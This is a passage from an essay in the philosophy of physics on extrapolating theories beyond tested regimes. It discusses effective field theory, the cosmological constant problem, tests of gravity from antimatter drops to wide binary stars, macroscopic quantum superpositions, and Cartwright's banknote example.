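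Rivat's version of Newton's theory gives this reply some support. General relativity was a very unexpected successor, since it replaced a force with curved space and time. Yet its effects on slowly moving planets are still small correction terms that shrink with distance. Rivat notes that adding such terms to match a new theory is largely ad hoc, and that this case doesn't guarantee that every future theory can be handled the same way. But the case shows that a new theory can use very different concepts from the old one and still change its predictions only slightly.

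Fraser and Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, use the renormalization group to defend realism. Williams argues that effective theories support a realist reading if philosophers attend to how physicists use them. Many philosophers had considered these theories unfit for telling us what the world is like, since nobody believes them at every scale. Williams replies that the details at the shortest distances are largely irrelevant to what a theory implies in the regime where it is reliable. Fraser adds that this helps to identify the trustworthy parts of a theory in advance. A physicist today can vary the high-energy details of the Standard Model on paper and see which low-energy features stay the same, whereas Newton could not have known which parts of his theory would survive.

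This is an advantage over the usual realist strategy of looking back to see which parts of past theories survived. But Fraser's method, which varies the details on paper, tests only the variations somebody has thought to include, so it depends on an answer to Ruetsche's objection.

In *A Problem of Scale*, Ruetsche (2025) questions the standard explanation of why most interactions become negligible as physicists lower the cutoff. To compare constants that have different units, physicists multiply each by a power of the cutoff, which turns it into a pure number. For most interactions this factor shrinks as the cutoff is lowered, and she argues that the explanation depends almost entirely on that shrinkage. Physicists chose the factor for convenience. A fixed energy would cancel the units equally well, and the resulting numbers would not shrink.

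She questions the claim that the renormalization group explains why our best theories have such a simple form, and her doubt seems fair. It applies less to the estimates of error, because Fermi's constant contributes about $G_FE^2$, or about $10^{-5}$ at 1 GeV and $10^{-11}$ at 1 MeV, whichever convention a physicist uses.

Ruetsche also objects that the explanation leads us to expect only the simple interactions to matter at low energies, yet Fermi's theory consists entirely of an interaction that should have become negligible. The likely answer is that a very small effect can still be noticeable when no larger effect hides it. No stronger interaction turns a neutron into a proton, so people can observe beta decay even though the interaction that causes it is extremely weak.

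### What such a theory lets us believe

Rivat agrees that an effective theory can be reliable within its limits, but thinks it justifies far fewer beliefs about what exists than realists would like. In his view, we should believe in something only if the theory can describe its essential properties within the regime where the theory is reliable. A quantum field fails this test because, by definition, it has properties at every point of space, including points far closer together than the cutoff allows. Rivat concludes that the usual description of a continuous field is not even approximately accurate if taken literally.

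Rivat considers some replacements and finds problems with each. Fraser suggests believing in the correlations between field values at widely separated points. Rivat objects that the values of these correlations depend partly on how physicists set up the calculation, and that someone who believes only in observable things could accept them too. He finds a similar difficulty with particles, and if a grid of points replaced continuous space, the choice of which grid is real would be arbitrary. He tentatively suggests treating a theory's claims as true or false only relative to a range of scales. A claim about a continuous field would then be a claim about matter at large distances.

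Dougherty finds a further difficulty in quantum electrodynamics, some of whose predictions are correct to one part in ten billion. The simplest cutoff ignores everything above a certain energy. If physicists applied it to the electromagnetic field, the probabilities of the possible outcomes would no longer add up to 100%, even at the low energies where realists want to trust the theory. Dougherty deliberately uses a naive version of the realist view here to show what a better one needs. A conservative realist, who reads the mathematics literally, can reject the naive version but has no alternative to offer. A more radical realist can work out case by case which parts of the mathematics describe anything. Dougherty thinks this approach can account for quantum electrodynamics, though it still needs much development.

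None of this makes the predictions less trustworthy. Physicists can apply a cutoff to electromagnetism in ways that keep the probabilities consistent, and their results agree with experiment.

### The energy of empty space

Most interactions in an effective field theory matter less at lower energies, but a few quantities matter more. The most troublesome is the energy of empty space. According to general relativity, this energy affects how the universe expands, and astronomers can estimate it from the acceleration of that expansion. If it accounts for all of the acceleration, its density is about $(0.0023\ \text{eV})^4$ in the units that particle physicists use. Effective field theory leads physicists to expect a density of around $\Lambda^4$.

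| Cutoff | Energy to which it corresponds | Expected density divided by measured density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 eV | Visible light | About $10^{12}$ |
| $10^9$ eV | Carroll's limit for everyday life | About $10^{47}$ |
| $10^{11}$ eV | Carroll's cutoff for the Core Theory | About $10^{55}$ |
| $10^{28}$ eV | Where gravity should need a quantum theory | About $10^{123}$ |

This is the cosmological constant problem, named after the term in Einstein's equations that represents such an energy. Matching the measured density would require a cutoff of about 0.0023 electronvolts, which corresponds to a distance of just under a tenth of a millimetre. Quantum field theory works extremely well at far higher energies. So the expected separation between large and small scales appears to fail within the range of energies where the theory has been tested.

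A similar problem affects the mass of the Higgs boson. Many physicists expected new particles at around 1,000 GeV to explain why this mass is so small, but the Large Hadron Collider has not found any.

Carroll sets aside the energy of empty space. That is reasonable for his purposes, because physicists can put the measured value into the theory by hand, and the energy has no noticeable effect on anything smaller than a galaxy. But the problem counts against the assumption that constants are usually close to 1, and his step 4 and every estimate of a cutoff partly depend on that assumption.

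In both cases the measured quantity is much smaller than expected. If the neglected terms in the Core Theory were also smaller than expected, its everyday predictions would be even more accurate than Carroll assumes. But it would be harder to estimate where the theory will fail, because a small constant can make a nearby cutoff look distant. A weakly interacting W boson with a mass of 12 GeV would have had this effect in Fermi's theory.

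Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, suggests that physicists may be wrong in their usual assumption that what happens at large distances depends entirely on what happens at small ones. Under that assumption, the measured energy of empty space requires two large quantities at short distances to cancel almost exactly, which seems an extraordinary coincidence. If the large-scale value were more basic, the cancellation would follow from it.

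Her main argument for this is that the renormalization group usually works in both directions. For example, physicists measure the strength of the strong nuclear force at one energy and correctly calculate it at higher ones. But she warns against relying on this too much, because the calculation goes wrong if the low-energy theory is missing a heavy particle or a very small term. She presents her view as a possibility worth exploring and says her arguments are not conclusive.

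Her proposal would leave most low-energy predictions unchanged, but it raises the worry that theories might also fail at very large distances, which an energy cutoff cannot address. Fermi's theory was wrong at high energies, so estimates based on short-distance physics were appropriate. Those estimates would not have helped with a law of gravity that changed over the distances between galaxies.

### Which step this blocks

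Effective field theory blocks step 2 of the argument from theoretical limits when a theory is extended to new circumstances at energies that physicists have already tested. Step 2 relies on tied rivals, such as a theory that matches the Core Theory in every collider but differs noticeably from it in a new chemical. If such a rival belonged to the same framework, the difference would have to come from neglected terms, which are far too small at chemical energies, or from unknown particles or forces of kinds that experiments have nearly all excluded. The rival must therefore break one of the framework's assumptions. If those assumptions hold, step 4 doesn't follow for this kind of extension, even if step 3 is true of many older theories.

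Above the cutoff, the method supports step 2 instead. Theories with different values for the unmeasured constants fit the low-energy data about equally well but make different predictions at high energies. Even the sign of a correction term may be unknown, as it was for the pendulum when the only data came from 5-degree swings.

The assumptions are that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold closely enough, that the fields are weak, that the list of symmetries is right, and that no neglected constant is enormous. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that all of these are true can be at least about 95% confident in a prediction that follows from them, and more confident if the prediction might hold even when an assumption fails. That is much better than the even odds that two equally plausible tied rivals would leave. The evidence for the assumptions is far broader than the evidence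 for any single law of force, but it also comes from tested conditions. In 1956 most physicists would have included parity among the symmetries, and experiments then showed that the weak force violates it.

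## New tests beyond the old regime

Chien-Shiung Wu's group discovered parity violation by lining up cobalt nuclei, which nobody had done in decades of work on beta decay. Physicists have extended other tested regimes by creating or observing new conditions. It can be hard to tell whether conditions are new, because experiments that look very different may test a theory in almost the same regime.

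### A map of gravity

Baker, Psaltis and Skordis (2014), in *Linking Tests of Gravity On All Scales*, put existing and planned tests of general relativity on one map with two axes. For an object at a distance $r$ from a mass $M$, the coordinates are

$$\epsilon=\frac{GM}{rc^2},\qquad \xi=\sqrt{48}\,\frac{GM}{r^3c^2}$$

They call the first coordinate the potential. This is the ratio that nobody had a reason to rank the planets by before Einstein, and it gets close to 1 at the edge of a black hole. The second coordinate measures the curvature of space and time. Both are needed because a black hole of ten million solar masses has the same potential at its edge as one of ten solar masses, but only a trillionth of the curvature. *Probes and Tests of Strong-Field Gravity with Observations in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2008) had already used almost the same axes.

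Some rough positions, calculated from the two formulas, are as follows. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Place | Potential | Curvature (per square centimetre) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a black hole of ten solar masses | 0.5 | $4\times10^{-13}$ |
| Low orbit around the Earth | $6\times10^{-10}$ | $9\times10^{-27}$ |
| Mercury's orbit | $3\times10^{-8}$ | $5\times10^{-33}$ |
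| Neptune's orbit | $3\times10^{-10}$ | $10^{-38}$ |
| 10,000 AU from a star like the Sun | $10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-46}$ |

Baker and colleagues found that general relativity has been tested at about the same curvature in three very different settings: pairs of orbiting pulsars, satellites near the Earth and the young universe in which helium formed. The theory agrees with observations in all three, but this is no evidence against a change in Einstein's equations below some much lower curvature.

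The map also has a "desert", a range of curvatures from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{-50}$ per square centimetre where there were no tests. In the Sun's field, this range begins just beyond Neptune and ends a little beyond the nearest star. The thoroughly tested solar system lies at higher curvatures, and cosmology lies at lower ones. General relativity fits cosmological observations only if the universe contains large amounts of unseen matter and "dark energy", the name for whatever makes its expansion accelerate. Only galaxies span the desert, and their gas and stars behave in complicated ways that could hide a small change in gravity.

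Many of the tests on the map were still plans in 2014, but physicists have since carried out several of those at high gravitational potential. The LIGO detectors in the United States recorded the first gravitational waves from merging black holes in 2015. In 2022 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, published an image of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2023) places this image in a previously unexplored part of the map. Astronomers already knew the black hole's mass from the orbits of stars much farther out, so the team could predict the size of its shadow. The measured size agreed with the prediction to within about 10%.

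The desert has filled more slowly. *The Novel Probes Project* (2019) still reported only galaxies there. *The local dark sector* (2019) proposed sending a spacecraft 150 AU from the Sun, which would reach about two orders of magnitude in curvature into a desert that spans twelve. Pairs of stars that orbit each other at 1,000 to 30,000 AU are much deeper in, at curvatures of about $10^{-43}$ to $10^{-47}$ per square centimetre, and astronomers now have good data on thousands of them.

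Baker and colleagues point out that a change in gravity could depend on acceleration, density or distance instead of potential or curvature. Each of those three quantities corresponds to a sloping line on their map. If the theory ever failed a test, the slope of the boundary between that test and the ones it passed would help to identify which quantity matters. Until then, the empty regions of the map show where nobody has tested gravity, but it could still behave unexpectedly in the regions where tests have been done.

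### Dropping antimatter

General relativity predicts that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) reports that the MICROSCOPE satellite confirmed this for titanium and platinum to about one part in $10^{15}$. *Free-falling atoms in space put a new twist on Galileo's gravity test* (Conover, 2026) reports that rubidium atoms on China's Tiangong space station also fell with the same acceleration.

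Until 2023 nobody had directly observed antimatter falling. Most antiparticles that physicists can store are electrically charged, and an electric field of a ten-millionth of a volt per metre pulls on an antiproton as strongly as the Earth's gravity does. Anderson, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Observation of the effect of gravity on the motion of antimatter*, avoided this problem by using antihydrogen, which consists of an antiproton and a positron and has no overall charge.

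Their apparatus at CERN, ALPHA-g, is a vertical magnetic trap with a coil at each end, about 26 centimetres apart. Over four hours they collected roughly a hundred antihydrogen atoms. They then weakened both end coils over 20 seconds and recorded where the escaping anti-atoms hit the walls and annihilated. If antihydrogen falls like hydrogen, about 80% should leave through the bottom.

The peak field was 1.74 teslas, but a difference of only 0.00045 teslas between the two coils would push an anti-atom with a force equal to its weight, which could be mistaken for gravity. The group therefore deliberately made the fields unequal, by different amounts, to find the setting at which the magnetic push cancelled gravity. The table gives four of the eleven settings, with the push as a multiple of the weight of a hydrogen atom.

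| Magnetic push | Escaped through the top | Escaped through the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 upwards | 152 | 17 |
| 1 upwards | 70 | 63 |
| None | 37 | 95 |
| 3 downwards | 8 | 148 |

The numbers are nearly equal when the upward push matches the weight of ordinary hydrogen. The group compared all the settings with simulations and found that antihydrogen accelerates downwards at 0.75 times $g$, the normal gravitational acceleration. The uncertainty is ±0.13 from the data and measurements and ±0.16 from the simulations. If gravity had no effect on antihydrogen, a result at least this extreme would have a probability of about 3 in 10,000. If antihydrogen accelerated upwards at $g$, the probability would be less than one in $10^{15}$.

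The test extended the tested regime to antimatter, but with an accuracy of only about 20%. A theory in which antihydrogen falls at 0.9 $g$ fits the result just as well as general relativity does. *CERN AD/ELENA Antimatter Program* (2025) reports that the ALPHA group reproduced the result in 2024 and expects to reach an accuracy of 1% or better with the existing machine.

There is also a question about what the group dropped. Most of an antiproton's mass comes from the energy that holds it together, and *What Exactly is Antimatter (Gravitationally Speaking)?* (2024) estimates that only a fraction $f$ of about one third counts as antimatter. If the Earth repelled that part and attracted the rest, the acceleration would be

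$$a=(1-2f)\,g\approx 0.33\,g$$

Even if gravity repelled antiparticles, antihydrogen would still fall, but more slowly than ordinary hydrogen. Its measured acceleration is higher than this hypothesis predicts by 0.42 ± 0.23 times $g$, which makes the repulsion unlikely but does not rule it out. Leonard Schiff had already argued against it indirectly in 1958. Ordinary atoms also contain short-lived antiparticles, in proportions that differ between elements, so a repulsion should make different elements fall at different rates, and experiments had found no such difference. A direct test might use muonium, an electron bound to an antimuon, because the antimuon is not made of smaller parts and has more than 99% of the atom's mass. *Synthesis of a high intensity, superthermal muonium beam* (2025) describes a beam intended for such experiments.

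### How large can a quantum object be?

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition, a state that combines different positions. From 1980 onwards, the physicist Anthony Leggett argued that we should not assume large objects can be in superpositions just because electrons and atoms can. The equations contain no limit on size, so they can predict that a measuring instrument will be in a superposition of different readings, which nobody has ever seen.

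The standard answer is decoherence. Air molecules and light constantly bounce off a large object, which quickly makes the effects of any superposition impossible to detect. Leggett accepted this, but replied that it explains only why people don't notice the superposition and leaves open whether the instrument has one definite reading. He was also not satisfied with superconductivity and similar effects as evidence. They involve huge numbers of particles, but most of these effects do not require the whole object to be in two clearly different states at once.

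In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published a rival theory of the kind he had in mind. In their theory, every proton and neutron has a one in $10^{16}$ chance each second of suddenly becoming localised, which also localises any object it belongs to. A single atom can stay in a superposition for millions of years. A one-microgram grain contains about $6\times10^{17}$ protons and neutrons, so it would be localised about 60 times a second.

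In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) looked for superpositions of sodium clusters about 8 nanometres across. Each cluster had more than 7,000 atoms and a mass of around 170,000 daltons (one dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). The University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* lists the previous record, from 2019, as 25,000 to 28,000 daltons.

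The clusters flew through three gratings made of ultraviolet light, just under a metre apart. The light in the bright stripes of the first grating ionised clusters, removing them from the beam. The remaining clusters had passed through the narrow dark stripes, and confining a quantum particle like this makes its wave spread sideways. The second grating altered the spreading waves, which then overlapped and formed a striped pattern at the third. The group moved the third grating sideways, counted the clusters that got through, and found stripes with a contrast of about 10%.

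Stripes alone would not have been enough, because ordinary particles flying through gratings can also cast a striped shadow. The two theories predict different contrasts. For the push that the second grating gives the clusters, the quantum calculation contains

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi L}{L_T}\right),\qquad L_T=\frac{d^2mv}{h}$$

where $L$ is the distance between gratings, $d$ the spacing of their stripes, and $m$ and $v$ the mass and speed of the cluster. The classical calculation has the angle $\pi L/L_T$ in place of its sine. This is the same shortcut as in the schoolbook pendulum formula, and it fails for the same reason when the angle is large. For the 170,000-dalton clusters the angle is about 2.5 radians, and its sine is about 0.6. When the group varied the power of the second laser, the contrast followed the quantum prediction and clearly disagreed with the classical one.

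They also saw stripes, with a much higher contrast of 66%, for clusters of 400,000 to a million daltons. These results don't extend the tested regime. At a million daltons the angle is 0.44 and its sine is 0.42, so the two theories predict almost the same pattern. To distinguish them at that mass, the group would have to slow the clusters from 160 metres per second to about 25.

Physicists compare such experiments using a logarithmic score for how strongly each one excludes theories that break up large superpositions. The sodium cluster experiment scored 15.5, an exclusion about ten times stronger than any before it. According to the University of Vienna, electrons would have to stay in a superposition for 80 million years to exclude as much. The result is still far from ruling out the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. With that theory's original parameters, a 170,000-dalton cluster would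 be localised about once in 2,000 years, and the flight lasts about a hundredth of a second.

How far an experiment has gone can be measured by the distance between superposed positions as well as by mass. Pedalino and colleagues mention a vibrating crystal of 16 micrograms in a superposition of two positions only $10^{-18}$ metres apart. The crystal was about 50 trillion times as heavy as a sodium cluster, but the clusters spread over more than ten times their own diameter. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, argue that physicists must define "macroscopic" before they can judge how well experiments probe the limits of quantum mechanics. As with the map of gravity, the best measure depends on which rival theory physicists want to test.

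Leggett's caution applies directly to Carroll's case for trusting the Core Theory in everyday life, because that case assumes quantum mechanics. Experiments have now supported this assumption for objects with thousands of atoms, and none has found a size at which it fails. Quantum mechanics could still fail somewhere between a sodium cluster and a dust grain, a range of about twelve orders of magnitude in mass. This hardly matters for most practical predictions, because physicists design rival theories of this kind to match quantum mechanics for atoms and common sense for dust.

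### Very short distances and very strong fields

A new force could add to gravity at short range and be undetectable farther away. Physicists usually describe it by changing the potential energy of two masses to

$$V(r)=-\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r}\left(1+\alpha e^{-r/\lambda}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the new force compared with gravity and $\lambda$ is its range. To look for it, the Eöt-Wash group at the University of Washington hangs a patterned metal disc just above a similar one that rotates, and measures how much the upper disc twists. Baker and colleagues cite the group's 2007 result, which excluded a force as strong as gravity with a range of more than 56 micrometres. In 2020 the group lowered this limit to 39 micrometres, using separations down to 52 micrometres.

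A force exactly at the new limit would strengthen the attraction between two small masses by about 60% at 52 micrometres, but by less than one part in a billion at a millimetre. No plausible improvement in millimetre measurements would have revealed it. Some physicists thought gravity might change at the distance that corresponds to the energy of empty space, just under a tenth of a millimetre. The experiments have also tested gravity below that distance and found no change.

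Laboratories can't produce strong gravity, but astronomers can observe it. In the Double Pulsar, two neutron stars orbit each other every two and a half hours. Their orbit turns by 17 degrees a year, about 140,000 times as fast as the part of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory couldn't explain. It is also shrinking by about 7 millimetres a day because the stars lose energy to gravitational waves. In 2021, after 16 years of timing, Michael Kramer's group reported that the rate of energy loss agrees with general relativity to about one part in 8,000.

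This test is hard to place on the map because the potential is only about $4\times10^{-6}$ at the distance between the stars but nearly 0.2 at their surfaces. *Testing Gravity with Binary Pulsars in the SKA Era* (2025) therefore compares experiments both by the curvature they probe and by the greatest curvature anywhere in the system. The difference matters for some rival theories. In 1993 Thibault Damour and Gilles Esposito-Farèse described theories that depart strongly from general relativity inside neutron stars but agree with it throughout the solar system, so tests using only planets would not reveal the departure.

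A pulsar that orbits with two white dwarfs provides a more direct check. Astronomers had only just discovered this system when Baker and colleagues drew their map. They have since found that the pulsar and the inner white dwarf fall towards the outer one with the same acceleration to about two parts in a million, although far more of the pulsar's mass than of the white dwarf's comes from its own gravity.

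Gravitational waves from merging black holes test general relativity where gravitational fields are strong and change quickly. The clearest signal so far reached the two LIGO detectors on 14 January 2025. It came from black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses, which merged into one of about 63. In 1971, Stephen Hawking deduced from general relativity that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. In this merger, the total grew from about 240,000 to nearly 400,000 square kilometres.

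After such a merger, the new black hole vibrates briefly like a struck bell. General relativity predicts that the black hole's mass and spin determine the pitch of every tone and how quickly it fades. The main tone is enough to work out the mass and spin, so any second tone tests the theory. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations detected a second tone in the 2025 signal, and its frequency agreed with the prediction to within about 30%. In a fuller analysis published in 2026, they used the whole signal and found that the main tone was within a few per cent of its predicted frequency.

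A physicist who treats general relativity as an effective theory would have expected these results. If corrections to the theory become large only where gravity needs a quantum theory, they should change the tones of a black hole this size by about one part in $10^{80}$. The observations are more informative about rival theories that allow large effects in strong fields.

An observation in one regime can also rule out rival theories designed for another. In August 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two merging neutron stars arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years, so their speeds differ by less than about one part in $10^{15}$. Many theories that explained dark energy by changing gravity predicted a larger difference, and physicists dropped them. Claudia de Rham and Scott Melville warned in 2018 that this may have been premature. The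 waves LIGO detects have frequencies close to the cutoff of many of these theories, where the theories' predictions about speed may no longer apply.

### Galaxies and the double bind

If gravity follows Newton's law, stars and gas far outside most of a galaxy's matter should move more slowly the farther out they are, as planets do. But in most spiral galaxies, the speed stays nearly constant out to the greatest distances astronomers can measure. Either the galaxies contain matter that nobody has seen, or gravity is stronger there than Newton's law predicts. General relativity gives almost the same answer as Newton's law in such weak fields. Astronomers had faced the same choice before, with the motions of Uranus and Mercury. An unseen planet turned out to explain the first, and a new law of gravity explained the second.

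For matter moving at speed $v$ in a circle of radius $r$, Newton's law gives the mass inside the circle as roughly

$$M(r)=\frac{v^2r}{G}$$

An orbital speed of 220 kilometres per second at 26,000 light years from the galaxy's centre implies a mass of about 90 billion Suns inside the orbit. The same speed twice as far out implies 180 billion. Someone who allows unseen matter can explain almost any set of speeds by choosing a suitable distribution of mass, so the speeds alone hardly test the law of gravity.

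To test a law of gravity on a galaxy, astronomers need to know where the mass is, but they need a law of gravity to find it. In 2003 the philosopher William Vanderburgh called this the dark matter double bind. He considered rivals that match general relativity in the solar system but differ from it at larger scales. He concluded that the motions of stars and galaxies do not favour general relativity over these rivals, and that astrophysicists have no good reason to treat it as correct at every scale. *Modified theories of gravity at different curvature scales* (2025) makes a similar point about cosmology, where researchers often cannot measure the mass independently and usually use the observations to draw conclusions about dark matter instead of testing gravity.

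The best-known rival is Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It adds one constant, an acceleration $a_0$ of about $1.2\times10^{-10}$ metres per second squared. Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, write the actual acceleration $g$ in terms of the Newtonian one, $g_N$, as

$$g=\frac{g_N}{1-e^{-\sqrt{g_N/a_0}}}$$

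For the planets, $g_N$ is tens of thousands of times $a_0$ or more, and the extra term is far too small to measure. When $g_N$ is much smaller than $a_0$, the formula becomes $g=\sqrt{g_Na_0}$. Setting this equal to $v^2/r$ gives

$$v^4=GMa_0$$

The distance has dropped out, so the speed stays constant far from the centre.

Because MOND gets the mass from the visible matter, it avoids half of the double bind, and its predictions could have failed for any galaxy. Cookson and colleagues, who argue against MOND, call its success in predicting the rotation of disc galaxies unparalleled. It does less well elsewhere. Galaxy clusters still seem to need unseen matter even under MOND, and dark matter also accounts for the pattern in the cosmic background radiation. If the usual form of MOND is right, the gravity of the rest of the galaxy should slightly disturb Saturn's orbit. Radio tracking of the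 Cassini spacecraft found no such disturbance, and combining this result with the rotation data gives a conflict of 8.7 standard deviations.

Detecting a particle of dark matter would be a much better way out of the double bind, because its properties would not depend on any theory of how galaxies rotate. Allzén (2024), in *Dark Matter*, describes more than 30 years of searches without a detection. The astrophysicist Dan Hooper bet in 2005 that one would come within a decade, and lost. Allzén finds that physicists have increasingly defended dark matter with other arguments, especially that it explains many observations at once, which he thinks needs more careful work. They also argue that astronomers have long inferred unseen matter, but he thinks the original astronomical papers show much less continuity than this argument requires. The failed searches have excluded many candidates, but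 they are weak evidence against dark matter as such, since it may interact with ordinary matter only through gravity.

### Pairs of distant stars

Some pairs of stars orbit each other thousands of AU apart, where the acceleration from their mutual attraction is only about $a_0$. These wide binaries avoid the double bind almost completely. Astronomers can estimate a star's mass from its brightness, using a relation that they calibrated on close pairs at high accelerations. Dark matter makes hardly any difference, because its usual estimated density implies only about five millionths of a solar mass within 10,000 AU of a star.

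*Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* (2026) justifies the test with reasoning very close to the argument from theoretical limits. Newton's law came from planets with accelerations above $10^{-7}$ metres per second squared, and general relativity's success in strong fields does not guarantee that it is correct in very weak ones, so extrapolating to them needs direct evidence.

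According to MOND, wide binaries near the Sun should orbit about 20% faster than Newton's law predicts. (The effect would be greater without the pull of the rest of the galaxy.) For a pair with a total of one solar mass and a separation of 10,000 AU, the Newtonian speed is 300 metres per second and the difference only 60. An orbit takes around a million years, so astronomers can't follow one. They use positions and motions from the Gaia satellite to calculate, for each of many pairs,

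$$\tilde v=\frac{v_{\text{sky}}}{\sqrt{GM/r_{\text{sky}}}}$$

where $v_{\text{sky}}$ and $r_{\text{sky}}$ are the relative speed and the separation as seen on the sky. If Newton is right, the typical value is the same for close and distant pairs. In MOND it rises by about 20% between them.

In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported that gravity at the lowest accelerations was about 1.4 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, based on about 26,500 pairs of stars. That would make the stars' speeds 18% higher, close to what MOND requires. Other groups found no increase. The main difficulty is that one star in a pair may have a faint, close companion that goes undetected, which can easily add more than 60 metres per second to that star's motion.

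Cookson and colleagues selected pairs within about 420 light years, with separations of 1,000 to 30,000 AU, and tried to remove such contamination. They found no sign of the 20% rise. For their cleanest sample, Newtonian gravity was up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. They also point out that one earlier dataset shows a signal when it includes pairs with $\tilde v$ up to 5, but not when the limit is 2.5. In MOND, no bound pair should exceed about 1.7. The anomaly reported by another group disappeared when they applied their standards to that group's data.

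The other side has published two papers this year. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample*, published in January before the analysis by Cookson and colleagues, uses only 36 pairs, chosen because astronomers know their velocities accurately in all three dimensions, and again reports an anomaly. It also criticizes some opposing studies for not checking their methods on pairs at high acceleration, where everyone expects Newton's law to hold. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026), published in July, applies strict quality limits to three samples, estimates the share of triple systems first, and reports that the anomaly remains. *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) argues that velocities across the sky are too uncertain to settle the question, and instead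 uses precise measurements of motion along the line of sight.

The factor of 1,500 overstates the support for Newton if the analysis might be flawed. If there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed analysis would favour Newton half the time whichever theory was true, the result favours Newton by a factor of only about 19. That is still substantial, and an effect that disappears when astronomers remove doubtful pairs looks more like contamination than a law of nature. The evidence seems to favour Newton at present, but the 36 well-measured pairs are a reason to keep the question open.

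A clear result in favor of Newton's law would extend the tested regime to accelerations around $a_0$, and so count heavily against theories in which departures from that law depend on acceleration. It would not rule out a law that changes with distance, which could match Newton's at 30,000 AU and still differ from it across a galaxy, a distance tens of thousands of times larger.

### Evidence about the early universe

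Evidence is even harder to get about the first tiny fraction of a second, when inflation is supposed to have happened. Baker and colleagues estimate that the curvature could then have been around $10^{55}$ per square centimetre. That is nearly seventy orders of magnitude greater than the curvature at the edge of an ordinary black hole, and far outside the range of their map.

Smeenk (2018), in *Gaining Access to the Early Universe*, distinguishes two kinds of trust in a theory. Scientists often accept a new theory provisionally, on weak evidence, because it helps them decide what to measure next. They need much better reasons before relying on it as a permanent part of knowledge, as they now rely on Newton's law for weak gravity and low speeds. Smeenk thinks even the evidence available to Laplace, a century after Newton, was not enough for this second kind of trust.

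In his view, theories earn it largely through the measurements they make possible. For example, a pendulum can measure the local strength of gravity because mechanics relates the pendulum's motion to gravity. Mechanics also indicates when the result will be reliable. Agreement between several such measurements is evidence that the quantity is real. The danger is circularity, which is greatest when every measurement of a quantity depends on the theory under test.

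A theory's success may also support only part of it. Eighteenth-century astronomers noticed that the planets' orbits confirmed how gravity depends on distance but not how it depends on the mass of the attracting body. Orbits determine only the product $GM$, so the masses could have any values if $G$ were allowed to differ between bodies. Laboratory experiments closed this gap by showing that $G$ is the same for different bodies. The double bind has no comparable solution yet, because nobody can bring dark matter into a laboratory.

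Smeenk accepts that a theory can have rival extensions into new domains that all fit the existing evidence. Physicists have often eliminated such rivals, but he argues that they did so by applying theories to accessible phenomena, where it was fairly clear what the alternatives were and whether different results agreed. He therefore doubts that Dawid can extend the same reasoning to theories with no accessible applications. His main example is eternal inflation, in which inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions that we can never observe.

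This objection is weaker against the claim that inflation happened in our own region, since that claim has observable consequences. But inflation still has weaker support than the account of how helium formed, because laboratories had measured the nuclear reactions separately. Physicists infer the properties of whatever drove inflation from the same pattern in the sky that inflation is supposed to explain. The simplest models offer an independent check. They predict that inflation produced gravitational waves with a strength $r$ relative to the variations in density, and that the number describing how the waves' strength changes with wavelength equals $-r/8$. So far astronomers have found no such waves, and $r$ is below about 0.036. The number to be checked would then be smaller than 0.005 in magnitude, far too small for any existing instrument to measure.

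## From laboratory or substitute systems to other systems

Physicists have hardly ever compared their laws with the motion of anything like a banknote fluttering down into a city square, even though it involves no high energies, strong fields or great distances. Much of the ordinary world is similarly untested because it is messy, so trusting a law there means extrapolating from tidier systems.

### Cartwright's banknote

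The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued since the 1980s that the evidence for physical laws comes almost entirely from specially arranged situations. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* discusses her banknote example, which she took from Otto Neurath. A small steel ball dropped in a vacuum obeys Newton's second law, $F=ma$, with gravity as the only force. A thousand-mark note dropped in a square swoops about and lands some distance away. The usual explanation is that the wind supplied an additional force.

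Cartwright asks how anyone knows the size of that force. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two masses at a known distance, and Coulomb's law does the same for two electric charges. No comparable rule gives the force of a gust on a creased piece of paper. Physicists can use Newton's second law to calculate the force from the note's motion, but any motion would then fit the law, so the motion can't be evidence for it.

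Cartwright, in *Against 'The System'*, therefore attaches a condition to the law. An object's acceleration equals the force divided by the mass so long as nothing affects its motion except things that physicists can correctly represent as forces. She thinks the planets and cannonballs meet this condition, but that we don't know whether it holds in the many cases physicists have not managed to treat with the law.

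Cartwright's *The Dethronement of Laws in Science* describes how much work it can take to meet such a condition. The Gravity Probe experiment at Stanford, which she observed for a time, put four gyroscopes into orbit to see whether curved space and time would turn their axes. The team spent over twenty years trying to remove every other cause of turning. In her view, this ensured that physicists could describe any remaining causes and put them into their equations.

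The outcome supports both sides in part. General relativity predicts that the Earth's rotation turns the gyroscopes' axes by only 0.039 arcseconds a year. After the launch in 2004, patches of electric charge twisted the gyroscopes in ways the team had not planned for. The team did not publish a final figure until 2011. It was 0.037, with an uncertainty of 19% instead of the 1% they had hoped for. Even extreme care did not keep interference out, but the interference was ordinary electricity, which the team could describe.

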